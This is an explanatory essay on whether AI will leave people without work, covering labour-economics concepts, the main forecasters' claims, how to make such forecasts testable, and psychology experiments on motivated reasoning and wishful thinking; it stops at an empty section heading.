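# Wishful thinking and motivated reasoning about technological job loss: how to judge the claim that people will always have work

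## The debate over technology and jobs, and the terms it uses

Technological unemployment is joblessness caused by machines or software doing work that employers used to pay people to do. People feared it long before computers existed. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Examining the “Lump of Labor” Fallacy Using a Simple Economic Model* (2020), Queen Elizabeth I refused a patent for a knitting machine in 1589 because she thought it would put knitters out of work. The Luddites smashed textile machinery two centuries later, and the economist John Maynard Keynes wrote about the same worry in 1930. In *The Economics of Work and Technology*, a Gresham College lecture, Susskind (2025) concludes that these fears have so far been misplaced, because there has nearly always been enough work and technology did not cause the shortages that occurred.

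The familiar claim that machines take some jobs and people then find others comes from that record. Artificial intelligence (AI) has put the claim back in dispute, because the heads of the large technology companies now say that within five to ten years they will build systems that outdo people at every economically useful task. The claim may still be right, but people may also believe it because it comforts them or because their income depends on it, and neither is evidence about jobs.

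"Unemployment" can mean two things in this debate. The first, which Susskind (2026) calls frictional in *A World Without Work*, occurs when enough jobs exist but the people who lost theirs cannot take them, because they have the wrong skills, live in the wrong place or cannot see themselves in that kind of work. The second, structural technological unemployment, occurs when there are too few jobs. Most of those who say that people will always have work readily accept the frictional kind but deny the structural kind.

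### How a trade can lose jobs while employment grows

Until the late 1970s, accounting clerks kept ledgers on paper. Changing one figure could take hours of erasing and recalculating, because every total that depended on it had to change too. VisiCalc, the first program with the modern spreadsheet layout, went on sale in October 1979 and did the recalculation in seconds. The BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything*, using figures from the podcast Planet Money, gives the result for the United States: some decades later, there were 400,000 fewer accounting clerks than in 1980 and 600,000 more accountants. A radio report on WFAE (2015), a public station in North Carolina, explains the increase in accountants. Once an answer cost almost nothing, clients asked more questions, such as what would happen if they hired more people or charged a little less.

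Economists have terms for the spreadsheet's effects on work. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) treats production as a set of tasks, each done by a person or a machine. The displacement effect is the fall in demand for labour when machines take over workers' tasks, as the spreadsheet took over the clerks' sums. The productivity effect is the rise in demand for labour when cheaper production raises output and spending. As number-crunching became cheaper, businesses bought more of it and could spend any savings on other things that people make or do. New tasks are work that did not exist before a technology and in which people have an advantage over machines. Some jobs in high finance, for example, consist of running scenarios through a spreadsheet, and they barely existed before 1979. The paper reports that about half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2015 took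 place in occupations where job titles or tasks changed.

The spreadsheet figures show a net gain of 200,000 jobs across the two occupations, but they do not show that any clerk became an accountant or that VisiCalc created all 600,000 of the new posts. The American economy grew over the same decades and would have needed more accountants anyway. The example establishes that a technology can eliminate much of one trade without reducing overall employment, but not that this is the usual result.

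Some do not. Acemoglu and Restrepo start from an identity:

wage bill = value added × labour share

The wage bill is everything employers pay for labour, value added is the value of what they produce minus the materials they buy, and the labour share is the part of value added that goes to workers. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, automation always lowers an industry's labour share and usually raises its value added, so the wage bill can rise or fall depending on which effect is larger. For example, an industry with value added of $100 million and a labour share of 60 percent pays its workers $60 million. If machines reduce the share to 50 percent, value added has to reach $120 million to restore that wage bill. A machine only slightly better than the workers it replaces will not raise value added that much. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think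 tank, gives the example of self-checkout, where four kiosks and one attendant replace four cashiers. Output per worker rises and employment falls, because the kiosks create little new work and shoppers have no reason to buy more groceries. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore reject the presumption that a technology that raises productivity must also increase the demand for labour.

### The lump-of-labour fallacy and its limit

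The lump-of-labour fallacy is the mistaken assumption that an economy has a fixed amount of work to share out. The economist David Schloss named it in the late nineteenth century. If the assumption were true, each job a machine took would permanently leave one fewer job for people.

American farming is the standard counterexample to the claim that technology reduces total employment. In an essay, the St. Louis Fed notes that agriculture employed 41 percent of the US workforce in 1900 and 2 percent in 2000, and that total employment did not fall as a result. Households sell their labour to businesses and spend the wages on what businesses make, which gives businesses a reason to hire. When a machine makes food cheaper, families have money left over for other things, and somebody has to produce those. The essay bases its guarantee that other industries will grow on the claim that human wants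 are infinite.

Optimists about AI often use this argument. *Will Artificial Intelligence Turn Out to Be a Dream Killer?* (2026), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, accuses "AI job-doomers" of the fallacy and points out that savings from higher productivity return to the economy as wages, profits and lower prices. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz makes the same accusation in *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*.

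The accusation is fair against anyone who counts the jobs AI could do and subtracts them from today's total. But the argument shows only that the amount of work will grow, and the optimist also needs to show that people will be hired to do the extra work. Susskind calls this gap the "lump of labour fallacy fallacy". His reasoning, set out at length on the economics blog Angry Bear, is that technology does enlarge the lump of work, but people will not necessarily be best placed to do the added work. His example, in the trade magazine HRM, is satellite navigation, which makes human drivers better at their job today. In a driverless car, the same system improves the car instead. Demand for journeys could then double without making drivers better off.

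Steven Byrnes takes the point further in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (2025), where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do what ambitious adults do, including founding companies and learning new trades. If there is no fixed lump of work for people, there is none for AI workers either, and they too will keep finding useful work. Taken alone, that principle suggests that labour of every kind keeps its value. But AI workers are also manufactured goods, which tend to get cheaper as factories make more of them, and this suggests that people would be competing with ever cheaper AI workers. Both principles have a long record, and they give opposite answers about wages. A commenter below the essay pointed out that in an economy with a hundred AI workers for each person, the unemployment rate could be 1 percent with every human out of work.

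None of this shows that people will not be hired. Susskind himself argues, in *What will remain for people to do*, that some tasks would probably be left to people even if machines did everything better, partly because machines would be more valuable doing other tasks and partly because customers sometimes want a human being. He adds that this doesn't establish that the pay would be enough to live on. Identifying the fallacy therefore rebuts one bad argument for pessimism but doesn't settle whether people will always have work.

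### The two camps

People who expect that there will always be work rely mainly on the historical record. In Fortune's *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok said that AI had so far only added jobs. He compared it with the ordinary turnover of the American labour market, where by his figures about 5 million jobs appear each month and 4.8 million disappear. The bank Goldman Sachs expects unemployment to rise by roughly half a percentage point while workers adjust, according to Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*. Confidence varies widely within this camp. Tawil groups the investor Marc Andreessen, who holds that technology never destroys jobs on balance, with the economist David Autor, who thinks AI could restore middle-class work if people use it well but says this is not a forecast. Tawil also describes a "patient"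 group, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread through the economy over decades. They are often counted as optimists, but someone can expect no collapse in the next fifteen years without predicting that there will always be work.

The other camp expects AI to cause lasting job loss. Its best-known forecast comes from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who spoke in 2025 of unemployment reaching 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. Transformer notes that the US rate has stayed above 10 percent for an extended period only in the Great Depression. The economist Anton Korinek explains the reasoning behind such forecasts. Intelligent machines would also learn the newly invented jobs and do them more efficiently than displaced workers could, leaving people "nothing to switch to". A popular version compares workers with horses,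 which became obsolete once tractors could do their work, though Economic Forces' *You are not a horse* (2026) rejects the analogy. Views vary within this camp too. Susskind considers structural unemployment possible but not inevitable, and pictures a gradual decline in demand for human work. Korinek allows that people might keep some niches, at wages below what they need to live. If a forecast of mass unemployment by 2030 failed, that would not disprove either position.

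### Why people believe a forecast, and whether it is right

Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants, whether for comfort, self-image, money or loyalty. The standard source is the psychologist Ziva Kunda's *The case for motivated reasoning* (1990), which distinguishes the wish to be accurate from the wish to reach a particular answer. Kunda found considerable evidence that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only as far as they can construct justifications that seem reasonable. Epley and Gilovich (2016), in *The Mechanics of Motivated Reasoning*, also stress that people do not simply believe whatever they like. For example, an accountant who dreads being replaced is more likely to search a pessimistic study of AI and jobs for flaws and accept an optimistic one after a glance at the abstract than to declare AI useless.

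Wishful thinking, which psychologists also call desirability bias, is narrower than motivated reasoning. It means judging a future outcome more likely because one wants it, or less likely because one fears it. Motivated reasoning can also produce a bleak forecast that the forecaster doesn't want to come true. For example, the founder of an AI company may have a reason to conclude that its product will replace half of all office staff, since that makes the product sound valuable, without hoping for the unemployment.

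Comparative optimism means rating one's own risk below that of similar people. *Comparative Optimism, Self-Superiority, Egocentric Impact Perception and Health Information Seeking* explains that researchers usually measure it by asking people how likely an event is to happen to them compared with the average person of their age and gender, or by asking for the two estimates separately and subtracting. People can be optimistic about themselves in this way while being pessimistic about everyone else. An accountant may expect software to halve the size of her profession and still expect to remain in it.

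People also get forecasts wrong without wishful thinking. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* separates motives from errors of thinking that can occur without them. Susskind largely attributes past false alarms about job loss to such errors, because a machine that replaces workers is easy to see and makes headlines, while the extra demand it creates elsewhere is scattered and hard to trace. Optimists can also make an honest mistake, since someone who has only heard of trades whose workers found other jobs will expect the same in the next trade.

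An observer will find it difficult to tell the two apart, and sometimes there is no error to explain. Suppose one worker in ten will lose a job to software, and the workers already know who will. Nine in ten can truthfully say that their risk is below average. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, argue that statistical effects of this general sort can make unbiased answers look optimistic. In five studies that controlled for these effects, they found no remaining optimism.

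These distinctions imply that a forecast about work can be true even if the reason for believing it is biased, and that a sound track record does not make it certain. A lobbyist might predict plenty of jobs nine times out of ten, whether or not the jobs were coming. That prediction should neither raise nor lower a listener's estimate of the odds, so it would be a mistake to conclude that jobs will vanish because the lobbyist has something to sell. A track record is stronger evidence the more the new case resembles the old ones. Accountants gained from the spreadsheet because it made what-if questions easy to answer but could not pose or interpret them. If software can do that part too, those 600,000 accountants are weaker evidence about what comes next.

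People in both camps have motives, so checking motives alone gives no basis for a forecast. Checking the evidence alone is also difficult, because the record on a technology this young is short and analysts must decide which past cases resemble it, how many years must pass before a job loss counts as lasting, and whether badly paid work counts as work. Reasonable people can defend several answers to each of those questions, so anyone with a preferred conclusion has many respectable ways to reach it. Most readers cannot redo the analysis and have to rely on someone else's judgement. Knowing what that person stands to gain helps readers see which of the choices to look at first, though it does not show whether the forecast is right.

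## Stating the claim so that evidence could count against it

As it stands, the claim that humans will always have more to do cannot fail. It has no date, so nobody can ever point out that the time is up, and "more to do" covers both running a hospital and weeding a garden. Someone who makes the claim could mean at least five things:

1. People will have useful things to do.
2. Somebody will pay people to do some of them.
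3. Most adults who want a paid job will have one.
4. The pay will be enough to live on.
5. The people who lose their jobs to machines will recover, in work and in pay.

People will almost certainly still have useful things to do, since parents would go on raising children even if machines did every paid job, but such activity doesn't provide an income. The other claims are less certain, and people often offer evidence for one as evidence for another. For example, endless human wants support the forecast that there will be more work to do, but not that there will be more jobs for people.

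People could also have jobs that don't pay enough to live on. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computing power can do all economically valuable work. People may keep some tasks that growth does not depend on, but their wages converge to the value of the computing power that could replace their work. That wage may or may not be enough to live on.

High employment doesn't guarantee that displaced workers recover. Klein recalls in *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won't happen* that competition with China eliminated about 2 million jobs in the United States. The loss was small nationally, but it devastated particular towns.

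### Who, where, by when and how much

In March 2026 Senator Mark Warner offered to bet that unemployment among recent college graduates, which Warner put at 9 percent, would reach 30 or 35 percent before 2028. ITIF's *Will AI Really Eliminate Entry-Level Jobs?* (2026) corrects the starting point to 5.6 percent, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's figure for December 2025. The rate was about 4 percent for all workers and 7 to 8 percent for young workers without a degree, so a forecaster who doesn't name a group can pick a convenient one afterwards. Warner's forecast looks extreme, since the highest rate for recent graduates in 35 years was 13.4 percent, in June 2020. But it is well stated, with a population, a measure, a threshold and a date, so the data could prove it wrong.

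"Entry-level" needs the same care, because it can refer to positions or to young workers. Fortune (2026) reported that entry-level positions in professional services had fallen 29 percent since January 2024, and that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen 13 percent since 2022 in occupations where AI could do many of the tasks. A 40-year-old starting again as a junior paralegal would hold an entry-level position but be too old to be counted in the second figure.

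Country matters because the claim is about people everywhere, but nearly all the figures both camps cite are American. If a US company replaces a call centre in Manila with software, the lost jobs don't appear in American figures.

In *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, the economist Bharat Chandar complains that people arguing about AI and work rarely say whether they mean five years, fifty or ever, which makes it hard to tell a disagreement about timing from one about what is possible. The economist Arnold Kling's forecast about a bet shows how much the date matters. Early in 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer, a sceptic about AI, offered the blogger Scott Alexander a wager that the US economy would still look normal on 14 February 2029. In *AI and the Economy*, Kling gave deBoer about a 60 percent chance of winning, but expected many or all of the bet's benchmarks for a normal economy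 to be breached within six or eight years.

Then there is the threshold. In *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, Berger (2026) defines persistent mass unemployment as something like 2009–13 or worse, lasting longer, and is reasonably confident that AI will not cause it. He does expect heavy gross disruption, meaning many jobs lost and many created, even if the net change is small. Others have drawn the line elsewhere:

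- Robert Atkinson of ITIF bet in 2015 that US unemployment would be below 7.5 percent in June 2025 and labour force participation above 60 percent. Metaculus' *Longbets series*, on a forecasting site, records that both came true.
- Grilo, in *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$*, put the limit at 8 percent for 2027.
- DeBoer's wager, in the terms that the forum user zeshen quotes, allows unemployment of up to 18 percent.

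An unemployment rate of 9 percent would breach Atkinson's limit and Grilo's, and deBoer could still call the economy normal.

DeBoer's wager also shows the problem with combining many conditions in one bet. It requires, among many other conditions, that no "occupational category" lose half its jobs. Kling points out that deBoer doesn't say how broad a category is, so a tiny one could decide the whole bet. Traders on the prediction market Manifold gave most of the individual conditions a chance of just under 90 percent, but the market on all of them together, *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, stood at 60 percent. If deBoer lost, a reader would have to find out which condition had failed before learning anything about jobs.

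The last choice is what condition to attach to the claim. Some optimists expect plenty of jobs because they think AI will stay limited, and others expect them however capable it becomes. Healthy employment figures in 2030 would fit both views, but they would not be evidence for the second, stronger one if AI had stalled by then. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI job apocalypse is 'unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history'*, notes that the camps are making different predictions about how fast AI will improve, how well firms will adopt it and how quickly new jobs will appear. A testable claim therefore needs to state its condition and how to measure whether that condition has been met. One possible measure is the Remote Labor Index, which the company Scale AI uses to test models on multi-day tasks that a freelancer might take on.

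### What each measure leaves out

The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force without a job, and the labour force includes only people who are working or looking for work. Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, and 50 of its workers lose their jobs.

| | Working | Looking | Unemployment rate | Participation rate | Employment-to-population ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 600 | 25 | 4.0% | 62.5% | 60% |
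| The 50 keep looking | 550 | 75 | 12.0% | 62.5% | 55% |
| The 50 give up looking | 550 | 25 | 4.3% | 57.5% | 55% |

If the 50 stop looking for work, unemployment barely changes. If they keep looking, participation, the share of adults working or looking for work, doesn't change at all, so Atkinson was right to pair the two measures. The employment-to-population ratio, the share of adults with a job, is the better single measure because it falls by the same amount in both cases.

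The employment ratio has its own weakness, since the bottom row would look the same if the 50 had retired. In an ageing country, both participation and the employment ratio gradually fall even without automation, so analysts often restrict them to ages 25 to 54. That solves the retirement problem but excludes most new graduates, who are the subject of many AI forecasts. The ratio also counts someone with a few hours' paid work a week as employed.

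Pay needs a separate measure. *Employed full time*, a series on FRED, the St. Louis Fed's data service, shows that median weekly earnings after inflation rose 11 percent, from $332 in 1979 to $369 in 2024, in 1982–84 dollars. But the series covers only full-time employees, so the median can rise when low-paid workers lose their jobs and drop out of it. This probably happened in 2020, a year of mass layoffs, when the median before inflation rose from $917 to $984, about twice the previous year's percentage rise.

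None of these measures tracks individuals over time, so a clerk who becomes a cashier at half the pay counts as employed both before and after. Testing whether displaced workers recover requires records of the same people over many years.

### The Andreessen Horowitz essay

In May 2026, David George published the essay that called the AI job apocalypse a "complete fantasy." He is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a firm with billions invested in AI. The essay is a good test case because it contains both kinds of statement, and they serve different purposes in the argument.

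Most of the checkable statements are about the past. a16z reports the decline of farm work, and also that electricity went from powering machines in 5 percent of factories to supplying almost 80 percent of manufacturing power by 1930. George also writes that the economy lost about 1 million bookkeepers to the spreadsheet and gained about 1.5 million financial analysts. Planet Money's counts of clerks and accountants were much smaller, and Klein writes that the number of accountants quadrupled in 40 years. These counts cover different occupations and possibly different years, so all of them may be correct, but a reader who wanted to check George's would first need to know which jobs and dates he meant. One of his forecasts has a date. He writes that, at the current rate, job postings for software developers will pass their pre-pandemic level in less than two years, so anyone will be able to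 check this forecast by May 2028.

The conclusion rests on statements that nobody can check. George writes that humanity "does not get complacent" and that new demand will create jobs "we haven't even conceived of yet". A failure to find such jobs could never count against his claim, because nobody knows what to look for. He denies that there will be "economy-wide, permanent unemployment", and the word "permanent" makes this very hard to disprove. After twenty years of 15 percent unemployment, a defender could still call it one of the "painful transitions" that the essay allows for.

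George also writes that the apocalypse story holds only if human wants suddenly freeze. No data are needed to refute this because, as Susskind points out, machines might do the extra work.

#### The travel agents

George's most detailed case comes from Ernie Tedeschi, an economist at the payments company Stripe. Travel agencies' payrolls have roughly halved since 2000, while average weekly earnings there rose from 87 to 99 percent of the overall average. George concludes that the agents who left found other work and that those who remained are "doing better than ever".

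Travel-agency jobs did fall by about half, from 185,200 in 2000 to 93,800 in 2025, according to FRED's *Employment for Administrative and Support and Waste Management and Remediation Services*, which includes the self-employed. George attributes the fall "almost certainly" to technology, but the period also included the September 11 attacks and the financial crisis. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that the industry's output fell 13.1 percent in 2001. By 2010, the number of jobs was already down to 92,600. Air travel recovered from both shocks but the jobs did not return, which points to online booking as the main cause.

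The pay figures are shakier. Tedeschi's ratio covers everyone who works at a travel agency, and agencies also employ people who are not agents. In the wider travel-booking industry, Data USA's *Travel arrangements & reservation services* lists managers and customer service representatives among the three largest occupations. Official figures for full-time travel agents themselves allow a comparison with the median for all full-time workers:

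| | 2000 | 2010 | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel-agency jobs | 185,200 | 92,600 | 107,000 | 93,800 |
| Travel agents' median pay, as a share of the median for all full-time workers | 86% | 82% | 81% | 92% |

The pay series is noisy (96 percent for 2002, 80 percent for 2006) and several years are missing. Still, on these numbers relative pay was lower in 2010, when half the jobs had gone, than in 2000, and the improvement came after 2019. Someone writing the same essay in 2019 could have used travel agents as evidence that technology destroys jobs and holds down pay.

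A higher average also doesn't mean that anybody got a raise. In an economy where average pay is $1,000 a week, an agency might have ten staff, five earning $990 and five earning $750. The agency's average is then $870, or 87 percent of the economy's average. If the five on $750 lose their jobs, the agency's average rises to $990, or 99 percent, though none of the remaining staff got a raise. Nothing in the essay rules this out. The Bureau of Labor Statistics describes how the make-up of the industry was changing as early as the late 1990s, when very small agencies lost ground to internet-only firms that needed no staff in local offices.

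Today's travel agents are not simply the ones who "remained", either. According to FRED, 79,000 women worked full time as travel agents in 2000, 23,000 in 2021 and 48,000 in 2025, so at least 25,000 of the women working full time in 2025 were not full-time agents in 2021.

As evidence that former agents found work elsewhere, George cites the employment-to-population ratio, which, adjusted for ageing, is about where it was in 2000. But the United States has some 270 million people aged 16 and over, so even if none of the people who held the 91,400 lost jobs had ever worked again, the ratio would have fallen by about three hundredths of a percentage point, far too little to notice.

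The case shows that a technology can eliminate half the jobs in a trade while national employment holds up. It is weak evidence that pay in the remaining jobs need not collapse. It doesn't show what happened to the people who lost their jobs, and George's argument depends most on their recovery.

### Amodei's forecast

The pessimists' best-known number is also less exact than it looks. In May, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) paraphrased Dario Amodei as saying that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20 percent in the next one to five years. The nearest direct quotation is a scenario in which cancer is cured, the economy grows at 10 percent a year and "20% of people don't have jobs". Taken literally, that 20 percent would not be an increase, since far more than 20 percent of American adults already have no job, most of them because they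 are retired, studying or looking after a family.

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that AI "could displace" half of these jobs in one to five years. Later in the essay, he describes the same prediction as half of them "being disrupted". A displaced job is gone, whereas a disrupted one may still exist with different tasks. The essay's section on the labour market gives no unemployment rate.

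Other writers have restated the forecast more firmly. Amodei explains in a footnote why he "can simultaneously think" that AI will disrupt half of these jobs in one to five years and that it may outdo everyone in one or two years. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) dropped the "can" when it quoted this line. In Klein's paraphrase, up to half of the jobs "will dissolve" within five years.

The jobs figure and the unemployment figure are separate forecasts, and arithmetic shows the gap between them. ITIF estimates that entry-level white-collar jobs make up less than 15 percent of the US labour force, so losing half of them would affect less than 7.5 percent. Added to an unemployment rate of 4.2 percent, that gives just under 12 percent if all these workers kept looking for work and none found any. To reach even 10 percent, about three-quarters of them would have to stay unemployed. A rate of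 20 percent would require heavy job losses well beyond entry-level office work.

ITIF uses the same estimate to argue that the forecast is no cause for panic. Losing half the jobs over five years would mean losing about 2.6 million a year, and American employers already lay off or fire around 20 million people a year, so the extra loss equals some six weeks of normal turnover. But this comparison treats a net loss of jobs as if it were gross turnover. Most people who lose a job in a normal year can take another like it because employers are always filling similar posts, whereas in Amodei's scenario those posts are gone.

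The forecast is also ambiguous because Amodei's emphasis shifted, as Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*. In May 2026 Amodei said that when AI automates 90 percent of a job, the remaining 10 percent expands to fill people's time. In June he said that lasting job loss might be intrinsic to the technology. The fairest version to test is the original one, whose window runs from May 2026 to May 2030. Unemployment was 4.2 percent in June 2026, so the predicted rise had not happened by the start of the window, but the forecast cannot fail until the window closes in May 2030.

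### Escape clauses, and two claims rewritten

Optimists tend to avoid being proved wrong by using words like "eventually" and "transition", or by appealing to jobs that nobody can imagine. Pessimists do the same with "could", "not yet" and "at some point". A careful forecaster may need some of these words, because the future is uncertain, but should attach a number to each, such as a probability for "could" or a year for "eventually".

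The claim is also hard to test if any rise in unemployment can be blamed on something other than AI. Peter McCrory, head of economics at Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that he did not expect noticeably higher unemployment in a year's time, "at least not because of AI". That qualification is reasonable, since a recession could raise unemployment by itself, but it would also let McCrory explain away almost any rise. His own research suggests isolating AI's effect by comparing workers whose tasks AI often automates with workers whose tasks it doesn't.

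A prediction can include a date and still be hard to test. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, as saying that a "drop in white-collar workers" at some point in the next five years was almost guaranteed. ITIF's *Hey, AI Job Doomers* (2025) offered to bet $100 that America would have more white-collar jobs in September 2027 than in September 2025. Neither defined "white-collar" or said how large the change had to be, and both predictions would be right if the number of jobs fell in 2026 and then rose above its September 2025 level by September 2027.

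George's thesis could be put like this:

> If AI can complete at least half of the tasks in the Remote Labor Index to a human standard by the end of 2030, then in 2035 at least 76 percent of Americans aged 25 to 54 will have a job, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual average.

The ratio was at or below 76 percent in every year from 2009 to 2013, the slump that Berger uses as a benchmark. An optimist who also means that the jobs will pay enough to live on should add a second statement, such as that median weekly earnings, adjusted for inflation, will be no lower than in 2024.

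And Amodei's:

> In the year to May 2030, the share of Americans aged 22 to 25 who work in management, professional or office occupations will be at most half what it was in the year to May 2025, as measured by the government's Current Population Survey.

Age stands in for "entry-level" here because the survey records age and occupation but not seniority. The unemployment forecast would be a separate statement that the US rate will average at least 10 percent over some twelve-month period ending by May 2030.

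Neither man has endorsed these versions, and either might object to the numbers. But the versions show that much of the disagreement is about timing, because both could come true. Office work for the young could collapse by 2030, and employment could be healthy again by 2035. Amodei himself writes that the speed of AI doesn't mean employment won't eventually recover.

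## What experiments show about wishful thinking

A worker who dreads losing a job has a reason to want the optimists to be right, but if that worker is optimistic, the wish may not be the cause. Before the 1932 US presidential election, 93 percent of Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, and 73 percent of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) points out that the same news about a candidate can make a voter both like the candidate and expect a victory, and that some voters switch to whoever seems to be ahead. To find out whether wanting an outcome changes what people expect, researchers have to control which outcome each person wants and then compare the forecasts.

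### How a wish affects reasoning

Ziva Kunda argues in *The case for motivated reasoning* that a wish affects which facts and rules people think of when reaching a conclusion. A student who wants to do well at university may recall past successes more readily than failures, and then work out why someone with their personality is likely to succeed. The student believes this is a fair review of the evidence, unaware that a different wish would have brought different memories to mind. An accountant may be doing the same if, whenever AI comes up, they remember that accountants kept their jobs after the spreadsheet arrived but never that many travel agents lost theirs to online booking.

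A wish can also change how much proof people demand. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies, one finding that it deterred crime and one finding that it did not. Both groups found more fault with the study they disagreed with, and they ended up further apart than before. Their objections, such as a small sample or a missing control, were legitimate, but they raised them selectively. A weakness of the experiment is that the two groups already believed different things about capital punishment, and it can be reasonable to look harder at a surprising result.

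Kunda's own caffeine experiment deals with this problem better. Men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Men had presumably heard the same things about caffeine, but heavy and light consumers did not differ among the men. They also did not differ among the women when the article described the risk as minor.

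Wishful thinking has limits, because people still need a justification that seems reasonable. In a later caffeine experiment, readers with a reason to doubt a study still recognised its stronger points, though they rated them lower than other readers did. In the capital punishment experiment, people who had read one study but no criticism of it yet moved towards its conclusion, whichever side they had started on.

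Wanting to be accurate helps in some cases. People who expected to justify their judgements to others were less prone to several common errors, but only if they knew before seeing the evidence that they would have to do so. Wanting to be accurate doesn't help people who know no better method than the one they are using.

Most research on motivated reasoning concerns judgements that are never checked, such as whether a study is convincing, whereas a forecast can eventually be compared with the outcome. Krizan and Windschitl suggest that the prospect of being wrong, or badly disappointed, may restrain people's optimism. Evidence for motivated reasoning in general therefore doesn't establish that wishes distort forecasts.

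### The price of a comforting belief

False beliefs lead to worse decisions, so economists have asked why anyone would hold them. In *Optimal Expectations*, Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) answer that expectations affect how people feel long before the outcome arrives. Someone who expects a good income for life enjoys the thought today but saves too little. In their model, people spend more early in life than accurate beliefs would justify. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole had earlier modelled self-deception as requiring mental effort.

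Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, put these ideas into one model. Suppose the evidence suggests some probability that a person is in danger, and the person settles on a belief that is lower by an amount *d*. Slightly rearranged, the model gives:

net benefit = σqZ × d − (M/2 + λ) × d²

The first term is the relief, which depends on how bad the feared event would be (*Z*), the chance that it happens if the danger is real (*q*), and how much the person suffers from dreading it (σ). The second term is the downside, which depends on the reward for an accurate belief (*M*) and the mental effort of believing something other than what the evidence suggests (λ). That effort is greater when the evidence is clear.

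Relief grows in proportion to *d*, but the cost grows with its square, so a small distortion is nearly free. Take σqZ = 1 and M/2 + λ = 5. Lowering the probability by one percentage point brings relief of 0.01 at a cost of 0.0005. Lowering it by 20 points brings relief of 0.2 at a cost of 0.2, which leaves nothing. The best amount lies between the two:

best d = σqZ / (M + 2λ)

Here that is 10 percentage points. The formula predicts more wishful thinking when the feared outcome is worse and when the evidence is ambiguous, and less when accuracy is better rewarded.

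A worker deciding whether to retrain could lose years of income by relying on a false forecast, so *M* is large. Someone with an opinion about national employment in 2050 loses almost nothing by being wrong. But people probably also dread losing their own job more than a general rise in unemployment, so we can't tell from the formula alone which of the two beliefs will be more distorted.

### Shocks, losses and flashing patterns

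Engelmann and colleagues tested these predictions in five experiments with 1,714 people. In the first, 60 people at a laboratory in Amsterdam saw a striped patch on a screen for 150 milliseconds and said whether it tilted left or right. They knew in advance which tilt carried a one-in-three chance of an electric shock within the next eight seconds, at a strength they had each rated 7 to 9 out of 10 for pain. Their answers had no effect on the shocks but could win them money, so the best strategy was to report the tilt as accurately as possible.

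The measure of wishful thinking is the percentage of harmless patterns that people identified correctly minus the percentage of dangerous patterns they identified correctly. The dangerous tilt was sometimes left and sometimes right, so a habit of answering "left" could not produce a difference. The later experiments took place online and replaced the shock with a loss of money.

| Experiment | People | What they had to identify | What was at stake | Wishful thinking (percentage points) |
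|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Tilt of one patch | Electric shock | 4 |
| 2 | 221 | Tilt of one patch | Losing £0.10 or £5 | 17 |
| 3 | 426 | General tilt of eight patches in a row | Losing £1 | 4 |
| 4 | 407 | Whether most of 100 dots were red or blue | Losing £1 | 8 |
| 5, losses | 300 | Tilt of one patch | Losing £0.50 | 14 |
| 5, gains | 300 | Tilt of one patch | Gaining £0.50 | −5 |

Across the first four experiments, people correctly identified 78.1 percent of harmless patterns and 69.8 percent of dangerous ones. If the two kinds came up equally often, people reported the dangerous one about 46 percent of the time, instead of the correct 50 percent. They leaned consistently towards the comforting answer but still identified most of the dangerous patterns.

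Engelmann and colleagues checked two of the other possible explanations. One is that the threat rattled participants. If so, they should have done clearly better in trials with no threat than in the other trials taken together, but they did slightly better in one experiment and no better in another. The other is that participants thought their answers could prevent the loss. But 81 percent knew at the end that this was false, and their bias was about as large as that of the other participants.

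The prediction about ambiguity held up in all four experiments. In the first, the bias was 2.4 points for the easiest patterns and about 8 for the hardest.

The experiments gave less support to the predictions about stakes and rewards. Raising the possible loss from 10p to £5 made people more anxious, but the bias grew by only 2.7 points, which could be chance. In the first three experiments, raising the prize for a correct answer, by as much as 200 times, did not reduce the bias. People took longer to answer and reported concentrating harder when the prize was larger, but the patch had already vanished, so they could not use the extra time to look at it.

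In the dot experiment people had up to 40 seconds and could count. A bigger prize reduced the bias among those who said they sometimes counted. The few who always counted were right 88 percent of the time and showed little bias, though there were only 36 of them and they may have been unusually careful people. Engelmann and colleagues conclude that people don't weigh the comfort of a belief against what they lose by being wrong, as the formula assumes. They suggest that people can deceive themselves freely up to a limit set by how clear the evidence is. Money would then reduce bias only if it led people to get clearer evidence. If the same is true of bets like Atkinson's and deBoer's, a wager on employment would encourage both sides to look up the figures but would do little to improve their judgement where no figures exist.

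In the fifth experiment, half the participants began with £16 and lost 50p whenever one of the patterns appeared. The other half began with nothing and gained 50p whenever it appeared. Both groups could expect to finish with about £8, but only the first showed wishful thinking. The second leaned slightly towards pessimism, possibly as insurance, because someone who correctly reports "no gain" still has a chance of the accuracy bonus. Engelmann and colleagues take this contrast as a sign that fear drives wishful thinking more than desire does.

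### Cards, trivia questions and toy cars

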